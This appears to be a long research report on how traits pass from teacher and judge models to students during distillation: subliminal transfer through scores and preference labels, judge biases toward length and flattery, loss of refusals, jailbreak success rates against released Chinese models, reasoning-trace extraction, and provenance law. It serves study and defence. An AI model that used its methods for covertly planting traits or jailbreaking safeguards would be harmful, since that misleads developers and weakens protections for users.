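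| Lists | Quality | k | Neutral judge: score | Neutral judge: A | Owl-loving judge: score | Owl-loving judge: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Good | +1 | 8 | +1 | 8.5 | +1.12 |
| 3 and 4 | Good | −1 | 8 | +1 | 8 | +0.87 |
| 5 and 6 | Bad | +1 | 4 | −1 | 4.5 | −0.87 |
| 7 and 8 | Bad | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1.12 |

Multiplying each of the eight advantages by k and adding the results gives 0 for the neutral judge and about 1 for the owl-loving judge, so only the owl-loving judge makes the student fonder of owls. Its bias accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variance in its scores, so anyone reading them would see a judge that rewards good lists.

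### Preferences between lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested a simpler kind of feedback, in which the judge only picks the better of two answers. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations for each prompt containing a list of numbers. The judge had a system prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to produce each continuation with that prompt than with a neutral one. They labelled the continuation with the largest difference "preferred" and the one with the smallest "rejected". The student then trained on up to 30,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

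The researchers used two controls. One student trained on a neutral judge's choices, which shows the effect of the training itself. Another trained on the biased judge's pairs with the labels swapped, which should have made it favor the animal less if the labels carried the preference. Relative to the neutral control, the preference for cats on the researchers' measure rose 5.5 points with the normal labels and fell 7.9 with the swapped ones, a gap of 13.3. The gap was 13.2 points for lions but only 1.4 for pandas.

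Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison. That slightly understates what the judge supplied, because the judge also determined which two of the five continuations went into each pair, and there are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five. The swapped control does isolate the single bit, because it used the same pairs and changed only the order within each one.

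The method also differs from commercial judging because the researchers read the judge's internal probabilities and subtracted those of a neutral judge, which removed nearly everything except the bias. When they instead asked the judge to name the answer it preferred, as an API customer would, the results were weak and inconsistent. With a judge biased only by its system prompt, the student trained on normal labels preferred the target animal more strongly than the student trained on swapped labels on 0 per cent of questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. Successful transfer would have produced figures well above 50 per cent.

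### Full scores in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi kept the judge's whole score and used the same group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, in groups of eight. The judge was a copy of the student's model, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or earlier fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list.

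Training on such scores changes a student's answers about animals for many reasons, so the researchers ran every experiment in pairs. The two students in each pair started from the same weights and prompts, but one trained under a judge that preferred, say, elephants and the other under a judge that preferred tigers. The effect of the judge's trait is half the difference between the two students' changes in preference.

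The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the students' lists before training. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about one in 20 of the positive results should be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list during training and removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. The transfer disappeared in the two combinations they tested, although the students changed about as much overall as before. The removed part was a few per cent of the reward's variance, much as in the owl example.

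These effects are real but small. A typical one changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent between the paired students. The researchers also sampled full answers in 12 combinations. The students' choice of animal shifted in two, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Emission and absorption

Kim and Choi explain the pattern by separating what the judge's scores contain, which they call emission, from what the student learns from them. A judge emits a trait if scores for the same lists differ more between judges that prefer different animals than between judges that prefer the same one. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones. These scoring patterns remained much the same when the judge was told that it hated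 the animal, so they came mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt.

Absorption is the correlation between that difference in scores and k. In the owl example, suppose the judge had added its half point to lists 1, 3, 5 and 7 instead. Its scores would be just as biased, but the bonus would fall equally on lists that nudge the student towards owls and lists that nudge it away, so the sum would be zero.

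This is roughly what happened when the judge came from another model family, with Llama judging Qwen's lists and Qwen judging Llama's. The judges still expressed the trait in 45 of the 46 combinations, as strongly on average as before, but on different lists. None of the 46 showed transfer, and neither did any of 16 trials with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges. Half of those larger judges belonged to the student's own family, so a shared family was evidently not enough for transfer.

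Failing to detect an effect this small in any one combination is weak evidence that there is none, especially because the tests across families used eight pairs of runs each, while every positive result with the student's own model used at least 16. Pooling all 46 combinations gives a better estimate. The average transfer from the other family's judges was about an eighth of that from the student's own model, and its confidence interval included zero. The little that did transfer seems to have relied on cues that both models share. For example, the letters in "warbler" are the same for Llama and Qwen, but an association between warblers and large numbers is specific to one model.

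The researchers also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with the students still writing only lists. At the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed transfer, but in two of those the student had moved in the opposite direction from the judge's preference, so a developer can't assume that a rude judge will make a student ruder. Measuring absorption before training identified the three combinations in which nothing transferred, so a developer with access to both models could screen a judge in advance.

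Preferences between pieces of ordinary prose can pass traits to a wider range of models than preferences between numbers can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small OLMo model scored a public collection of 740,000 preference pairs. The researchers kept the 25,000 whose labels best matched a sycophantic or misaligned version of that model. Training on them strengthened the trait, and the paper reports that such effects also reach students built on different models. The scoring model wrote none of the text, but it could choose among hundreds of thousands of pairs, and prose offers many more shared cues than numbers do.

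### Tastes that anyone can see

A judge's more obvious preferences can pass to a student regardless of the student's particular weights. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, any student that can write long answers will learn to write them.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same Qwen base model on medical questions with five different judges, all using the same written rubric. Before training, about 4 per cent of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 76 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97 per cent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Answer quality also varied with the judge, as scores on a medical benchmark rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339. This is direct evidence that one company's model can influence another's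 through grades alone. The effect on length was fairly easy to correct. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers at the limit from 43 to 0.2 per cent without lowering their quality.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences in reward models and in commercial chatbots acting as judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the models' choices with those of human readers. The models preferred the version formatted as a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. People also liked lists, so the first figure partly reflects a shared preference. The reward models disagreed with people more often about jargon and vagueness, in over half of cases. The chatbots chose flattering answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about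 half the time for people.

Some of these preferences came from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and the models seem to have exaggerated this preference. Responsibility for a student model's preference for lists could therefore extend beyond the judge to whoever collected the human ratings.

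Some of a reward model's preferences also come from the base model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-word reply to a request for the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". The base models differed in the same way.

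Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many didn't close the gap between Qwen and the other two. A company that collects its own human ratings can therefore still end up with a reward model that keeps leanings from the Meta or Google model it was built on. The researchers didn't use these reward models to train other models, so how much of the difference reaches a finished chatbot can only be inferred.

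### Judges that favour their own students

Companies often use the same model to write training examples for a student model and to evaluate that student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that this can make the student look better than it is. They trained copies of Mistral-7B, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had all three teachers judge the students against each other.

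The bias measure is the percentage by which the win rate a student gets from its own teacher exceeds the average it gets from both judges. If its teacher gives it 62 per cent and the rival judge gives it 38, the average is 50 and the excess is 24 per cent. The excess averaged 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9 per cent when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8 per cent when they were more distantly related. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the pair.

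The judges couldn't reliably identify which answers came from their own students. They seem to have responded to familiar style and formatting, because rewriting the answers to remove style cut the bias between a GPT and a Gemini judge from 17.5 to 9 per cent.

Li and colleagues measured the bias in evaluation, but it could also affect training. If Gemma writes a student model's examples and then grades the student's answers, the student may get higher scores for sounding like Gemma. This would be worth checking in Nemotron 3.5 Super, for which NVIDIA used Gemma 4 31B to supply both translations and quality scores.

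### Training with several judges

Commercial developers combine several judges with rules that check answers automatically, which should weaken most hidden traits. If the judge that favours owls were one of four and the other three were neutral, averaging would shrink its half-point bonus to an eighth of a point, and the push towards owls would fall from about 1 to 0.25.

The form of the grade also affects how much bias it passes on. With a pass mark of 6, the owl-loving and neutral judges would pass the same four lists, so the push would disappear. A bias can change a right-or-wrong verdict only when an answer is borderline, which is rare for the mathematics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded for NVIDIA. Rankings give less protection. When Kim and Choi replaced their judges' scores with the order of the eight lists, they found no detectable change in transfer.

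Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring flattery, even if more judges with that bias are added. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of the four judges it compared lacked the others' length bias, so a well-chosen mixture may reduce that bias. Liu and colleagues got better results by also ignoring answers on which two judges strongly disagreed, but they warn that this could discard cases in which only one judge had detected a safety problem.

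Other features of commercial training could make transfer stronger. Kim and Choi trained for only 80 steps, on lists that gave the judges little to react to, whereas commercial student models write prose and train for much longer. Many companies also grade a new model with an earlier version of the same model, which is closer to the conditions in which hidden traits passed. The evidence suggests that a developer using a competitor's judge has more reason to check for length, flattery and vague claims than to look for a hidden preference in the numbers.

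### Why a score leaves less trace than text

Sixteen right-or-wrong grades contain at most 16 bits of information. Magistrali and colleagues estimate that the text of a single training example contains hundreds of bits, even when it is only a list of numbers. Much of that information is the teacher's choice of wording, which most lineage tests check for. A student trained on grades keeps its own wording and learns only to use some of it more often.

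Li and colleagues give a rough measure of the difference. The judges' bias towards their own students was 23.6 per cent when GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the students' training text, but 5.2 per cent when the two models only ranked pairs of the students' own answers. Students trained on these rankings apparently resembled their judges much less.

A student's distinctive habit can still hint at which judge scored it, but it seldom singles one out, because several of the judges that Liu and colleagues tested made the student long-winded. Training records would be better evidence. An investigator who had the student's answers and their scores could resubmit the answers to the suspected judge and see whether the new scores matched. For preference pairs, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a method called SALVE that recovers a written description of the trait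 from the data. Both checks need files that the student's developer has no technical reason to keep once the weights have been updated. If the developer deletes them, the fullest remaining record may be the judge's access log, like the one in which Anthropic says it found DeepSeek's grading requests.

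## Whether safeguards and political restrictions carry over

American AI companies warn that a student model can gain its teacher's abilities without its refusal to help with weapons or cyberattacks. US officials also fear that American models trained on Chinese ones will pick up Beijing's limits on political discussion. In the experiments so far, students have gained a teacher's skills more dependably than its refusals. The main test of political restrictions found no transfer, but it used a small amount of training material, all of it financial. Several released Chinese models have weak safeguards, but nobody has shown that distillation is the cause.

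### Why refusals might not come along

Developers protect their models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by running separate programs on their servers that screen requests and answers. A student model can't learn those programs from a teacher's answers. It can learn to refuse, but only if something in its training data teaches it to.

Alder, the imaginary company that trained a chatbot on 50,000 of Claude's answers, would mostly have wanted useful ones. If it asked Claude only about programming, the answers it collected might include no refusals. What its chatbot refused would then depend on the base model and on any safety training Alder did itself.

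The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation claims that distilled models keep their coding ability but have learned "little, if any," of their teachers' safety training. It cites no experiment for this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the milder claim that distillers copy abilities without building matching safeguards. This claim is easier to defend because it is about what the student's developer failed to add.

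### An attempt to copy refusals

If the problem is that the training data lacks refusals, the obvious fix is to add some. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on its replies. They tested the students on about 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, including six languages that were not in the training data. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

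| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only | Maths score before | Maths score after all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1 per cent of the time, so learning to imitate it made the students less like it in this respect. Llama's increase could be due to chance, but the other two students' increases appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. LoRA wasn't the cause, since Gemma's rate was nearly as high (19.8 per cent) when they trained all its weights. The rate also rose in three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

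Zhang and colleagues' best-supported explanation is that a student model may learn from o1-mini to engage with sensitive requests without learning to do so safely. Many of o1-mini's replies discussed a controversial piece of history, or played along with a risky role-play, while leaving out anything harmful. A grading model put 33 per cent of the replies in this "boundary" group and 57 per cent among simple refusals. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, though Gemma was still more than twice as unsafe. Some of the improvement may come from the smaller training set, which the researchers could have checked by training on a random sample of the same size.

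They also suggest that the students exaggerated the teacher's occasional lapses, and that the new training overwrote some of what the students already knew (catastrophic forgetting). They consider forgetting the most important cause and cite the lower maths scores as evidence. But after training on simple refusals, maths scores stayed low while Llama and Qwen became safer, so whatever lowered their scores was evidently not enough to make them unsafe.

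Some of Qwen's extra unsafe answers may reflect better language skills, because a model that can't write a coherent answer will look harmless on this kind of test. Before training, 87 per cent of its answers in Swahili were invalid. Afterwards it produced fewer invalid answers and more unsafe ones.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from o1-mini in particular. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless text written by people also weakened models' refusals. A teacher's own weak refusals can also pass to a student. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* when they weakened two teachers' refusals and trained students only on harmless data.

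### What reasoning traces add

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much ability a student model gains from a teacher's full reasoning. OpenAI had an Astra-class model do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of another model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers see and one on the exact traces. It then gave both copies a little reinforcement learning. The scores below are from two tests of cybersecurity skill at the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, as given in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

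| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browser software. The teacher had done only legitimate work, yet its traces made the student better at a skill that attackers also want. So a teacher that refuses every harmful request can still supply useful material for a harmful model. But these tests measure ability, so the scores don't show whether either student would have refused a malicious request.

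The traces didn't help under all conditions. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the student trained on traces scored 13.6 per cent. Perhaps the student trained on traces had learned to reason at greater length than the budget allowed.

Reinforcement learning also made more difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent, more than twice what the student trained on exact traces scored without reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after such training, data easily obtained from current APIs improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, so a developer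 that used more might close more of the gap than OpenAI's students did.

OpenAI concludes that it should protect the reasoning traces. It reports that attempts to extract reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra as first released. O’Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that paying customers need the traces too, because they are often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. According to 日本時事新聞, revised usage policies that took effect on the same day also ban using OpenAI's models to grade, rank or select data for building a replacement. This ban largely removes the doubt that OpenAI's business agreement had left about using its models for judging.

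### Political restrictions in a finance model

In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether political restrictions carry over from one model to another. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then asked both models about Chinese politics. Semafor reports that when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The OpenAI model answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

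A model might avoid a question about the Great Leap Forward because the subject is Chinese or because it avoids man-made famines in general. To distinguish these reasons, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, matching each Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. It paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, a Soviet famine. Four judge models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 scores given by people. The difference between the scores in a pair measures the restriction specific to China.

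CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), reported the results on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. On the core political questions, the teacher's average difference was 45 points, while each student's average difference was within 1 point of its base model's.

Several commenters thought this was obvious because the training data was about finance and contained nothing sensitive to China. Gorlla replied that most companies use distillation for narrow tasks like this one, and that the point was to test whether a restriction could pass through unrelated material. This is a fair answer for a bank that wants a finance model, but less reassuring for a developer of general-purpose chatbots. That developer's training data may include DeepSeek's answers about history, which a student model would learn directly.

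CTGT also used little training data. Its write-up, which a critic quoted in the discussion, lists 220 training prompts, 176 examples based on the student's own attempts and 181 completions for fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues used thousands of answers to pass preferences between different companies' models. Dang and colleagues needed far fewer examples, but their teacher and student were copies of one model. Gorlla expected no transfer in CTGT's test because the teacher and student had different starting weights. The company plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a model built on Qwen.

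CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, and let visitors question the models on a website. But it has not released the adapters, the small sets of added weights that turned GPT-OSS into student models of DeepSeek, so other researchers can't examine them or run fuller tests. Semafor adds that the study covers only one pair of models and left out refusals on general safety grounds.

The language of the questions can change the result too. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. A company with Chinese-speaking customers would need to test a student model in Chinese before ruling out an inherited restriction.

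CTGT's experiment suggests that a student trained on a narrow subject mostly keeps the refusals it started with. It doesn't support the Semafor reporter's conclusion that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails are too, because the student never had DeepSeek's restrictions in the first place. If so, a company starting from a well-protected model would keep most of that protection, but one starting from a base model that had never learned to refuse would get little.

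### Released models

Several organisations have tested models from developers that US agencies accuse of distilling American models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

How well the safeguards of DeepSeek's later V4-Pro held up depended heavily on the type of test. *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model blocked every harmful request the researchers made directly. When they tried to get round its safeguards, they succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area they tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI had estimated that the same model's abilities were only about eight months behind those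 of the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4-Pro is therefore the kind of capable model with fragile safeguards that the American companies warn about, whatever made its safeguards fragile.

Other Chinese models did better on some measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a public jailbreak, and seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

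In July 2026, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3, the model that the White House says Moonshot trained on Anthropic's Fable. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

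These comparisons help anyone choosing a product, but they can mislead about the models themselves. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through cloud services with the companies' screening programs on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. Some of the difference may therefore come from the screening. In the K3 tests, the institutes turned screening off for the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how the public versions of those models would have responded to the same tasks.

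### Whether distillation is the cause

Even a fair comparison between K3 and Fable would leave several possible explanations for a difference in refusals. Moonshot may have done little safety training, or may have wanted a model that refuses less. Its own later fine-tuning may also have weakened refusals the model once had. In DeepSeek's case, Struppek and colleagues found that a published jailbreak for V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Because DeepSeek's previous model already had this weakness, it probably comes more from how the company trains and updates its models than from anything V4-Pro learned from a new teacher.

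A developer's own choices also appear to shape its models' political answers. US agencies accuse DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of American models, yet CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek gave its models different political tendencies even though it trained R1 on American models' answers.

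People are tempted to attribute evaluation results to distillation even when there are other possible explanations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker performance at cyberattacks, but less computing power or less training on security tasks could also be the cause.

A controlled comparison could separate these causes. Suppose a base model gives unsafe answers to 6 per cent of harmful requests, and to 20 per cent after training on 50,000 of Claude's programming answers. Distillation seems to have added 14 percentage points. But suppose a second copy, trained on 50,000 programming answers written by people, rises to 17 per cent. Then

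effect of using Claude's answers = 20 − 17 = 3 percentage points

and the other 11 come from fine-tuning on programming at all. A third copy could train on Claude's programming answers together with its refusals of harmful requests, which would test whether leaving out the refusals does the damage.

The researchers would need to give all the copies the same safety training afterwards and test them again, because a difference that disappears at that stage would not affect a released product. They would need to test every copy in several languages and without outside screening. They would also need to compare the copies' abilities, since a more capable student may give more unsafe answers simply because it is able to. Finally, they would have to repeat each training run. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemma, the rate of unsafe answers typically varied by about 1 percentage point between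 runs, so a single pair of runs would be weak evidence for a difference of 3 points.

Moonshot could run a small version of this comparison with K3's base model and data. Outsiders can compare K3 with the earlier K2.5, but so much else changed between the two that they couldn't tell what caused a difference in refusals. Independent researchers could run the experiment on another open base model, though they would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude as the teacher.

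## Records of which models shaped a model

Moonshot could settle much of the argument about Kimi K3 if it kept good records. A developer's records can show which model wrote or scored each batch of training data, on what terms, and which later models trained on it. European law now requires developers to publish some of this information, and NVIDIA has named more than 60 outside models in one document. But the required forms don't cover several ways one model can learn from another, and a developer that used a model it was forbidden to train on has a strong reason to leave it out.

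### What a usable record contains

A batch is a set of examples that a developer produced in one way from one source. Its record should identify the exact version of the teacher model, since a name such as "R1" can cover models released months apart. It should also include a copy of the licence or terms that applied on the day the batch was produced, because these change, as Meta's did for Llama. Recording the account used to access the teacher shows whether the developer dealt with the model's owner or a reseller.

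Software can collect some of this information automatically. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models, and its *Distillable Models and Synthetic Data Pipelines with NeMo Data Designer* describes a setting that limits requests to models whose licences permit distillation. A customer who uses the setting relies on OpenRouter's reading of each licence.

Prompts and filters help explain why a batch lacks certain outputs, such as refusals. For a judge model, the developer needs to keep the scoring rule and each answer with its score.

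Suppose a company called Rowan trains a coding model, Rowan Code, using two teacher models and a judge model. The names and figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and role | Quill 3, teacher | Osprey 2 (February version), teacher | Assay 1, judge |
| Dates in 2026 | 10–14 January | 9–20 February | 2–9 March |
| Account and route | Rowan's own servers | Rowan's account with Osprey's developer | Rowan's own servers |
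| Licence | Apache 2.0, copy saved | Standard terms and written permission to train, copies saved | MIT, copy saved |
| Prompts | 40,000 programming tasks | 20,000 debugging tasks | 10,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each by Rowan Code |
| Filters | Removed 6,000 programs that didn't run | Removed 1,000 duplicates | None |
| Scoring rule | None | None | 0 to 10 for working, concise code; all 80,000 scores saved |
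| Later use | Rowan Code, Rowan Mini | Rowan Code | Rowan Code |

In June, a customer notices that the programs Rowan Code writes often skip the certificate check, which confirms that a program has reached the right server and not an impostor's. Rowan's engineers find the flaw in 6 per cent of the model's programs that connect to the internet, compared with 0.5 per cent for the base model.

They search the two teachers' answers first. Among answers that involve an internet connection, 80 of Quill's 2,000 skip the check, compared with 2 of Osprey's 1,000. This points to Quill, but Rowan also saved copies of its model at each stage. The model skipped the check 1.5 per cent of the time after training on both teachers' answers, and the rate rose to 6 per cent during reinforcement learning. The stored scores suggest that the judge's instructions contributed to this rise. Attempts that skipped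 the check averaged 7.9, against 7.1 for other working programs, because leaving it out makes a program shorter and Rowan had told the judge to reward concise code.

To confirm this, the engineers repeat the training twice. The final rate is 4.8 per cent without Quill's 80 faulty answers, and 1.2 per cent with those answers but a rule that penalises skipping the check. Rowan's own scoring rule did more damage than Quill's answers, and without the scores Rowan would probably have blamed the wrong cause. The last row of the record also shows that Rowan Mini learned from Quill's answers but not from the scores, so the engineers need to test it separately.

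A search for faulty code works because the flaw is visible in the text. If the flaw were a trait that wasn't visible there, engineers could still use the record to identify which batches to leave out of a trial run.

### The EU's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

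The technical documentation comes closest to Rowan's record. The EU AI Act's Annex XI requires it to cover the "type and provenance" of the data and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it. Regulators see this documentation only on request. Companies that build on a model receive less detail, but the Act's Annex XII also entitles them to information about the data's provenance. A firm buying a model for its clinic software could reasonably use this to ask which teacher models the developer used. The developer could reply that the annex doesn't mention teacher models, and Article 53 lets it protect trade secrets.

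Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

These obligations began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. It did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

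### What the EU's public form covers

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the public summary. In discussing distillation, the notice states that companies should be able to learn whether others have used their publicly available models for training. Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the developer created, or had someone else create, to train a model on another model's outputs. The developer must name each general-purpose model it used that is on the market, and link to that model's own summary if there is one. It need only provide some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

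The section also covers "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", so Rowan would have to name Assay. But the section excludes models that only clean or enrich data. If Rowan had used Assay to discard weak answers before training, Rowan could leave it out, even though a model that filters training examples can also pass on its preferences.

Public datasets are a larger gap. A developer reports them in a different section, even if a model wrote every word, and that section has no question about which model wrote them. If Alder and Cedar sold their chatbots in Europe, Alder would have to name Claude because it collected its 50,000 answers through its own account, but Cedar would not have to because it downloaded the same answers from a public website.

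Cedar might not have to name the dataset. The form requires names only for "large" public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the file would contain 50 million tokens. If Cedar trained on 10 billion tokens of public text, the file would be 0.5 per cent of it, so a general description would be enough.

Private purchases of training data, like the Claude transcripts that Anthropic says SenseTime bought, can also obscure which model another model learned from. A developer that buys such a collection ready-made has to describe it in general terms, which should include whether a machine generated the content. The developer has to name the collection only if the collection's identity is already public.

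### California's law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), approved on 28 September 2024, took a broader but less detailed approach. It applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, and required developers to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. A 2025 act that tidied the state's codes restated the main provision, which is available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

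The last of the law's twelve items is whether the developer used synthetic data generation, and the developer doesn't have to name the model that generated the data. A developer must also list the "sources or owners" of its datasets, but it could do this without naming the model. OpenAI's terms make the customer the owner of the outputs, so a developer that trained on them could list itself as the owner.

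| Entry in Rowan's record | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's name | Required for data made by or for the developer | Not mentioned, though provenance might cover it | Not required |
| Account and licence | Not required for synthetic data | How the developer obtained the data | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets |
| Dates | Latest date of collection | Not listed | Collection period and first use |
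| Prompts and filters | Removal of illegal content | Curation methods | Cleaning and its purpose |
| Judge | Name, if its feedback trained the model | Training methods | Not required |
| Later models trained on the batch | Not required | Not listed | Not required |

### What developers have published

Few developers published EU summaries at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five after an exhaustive search in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none by March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Enforcement seems to have helped. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared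 to need one but had none.

NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, dated 10 August 2026, lists more than 60 outside models that generated training data. They include 24 from Alibaba and ten from DeepSeek, along with models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The summary also names eleven in-house teacher models, each specialised in a subject such as search or competitive coding.

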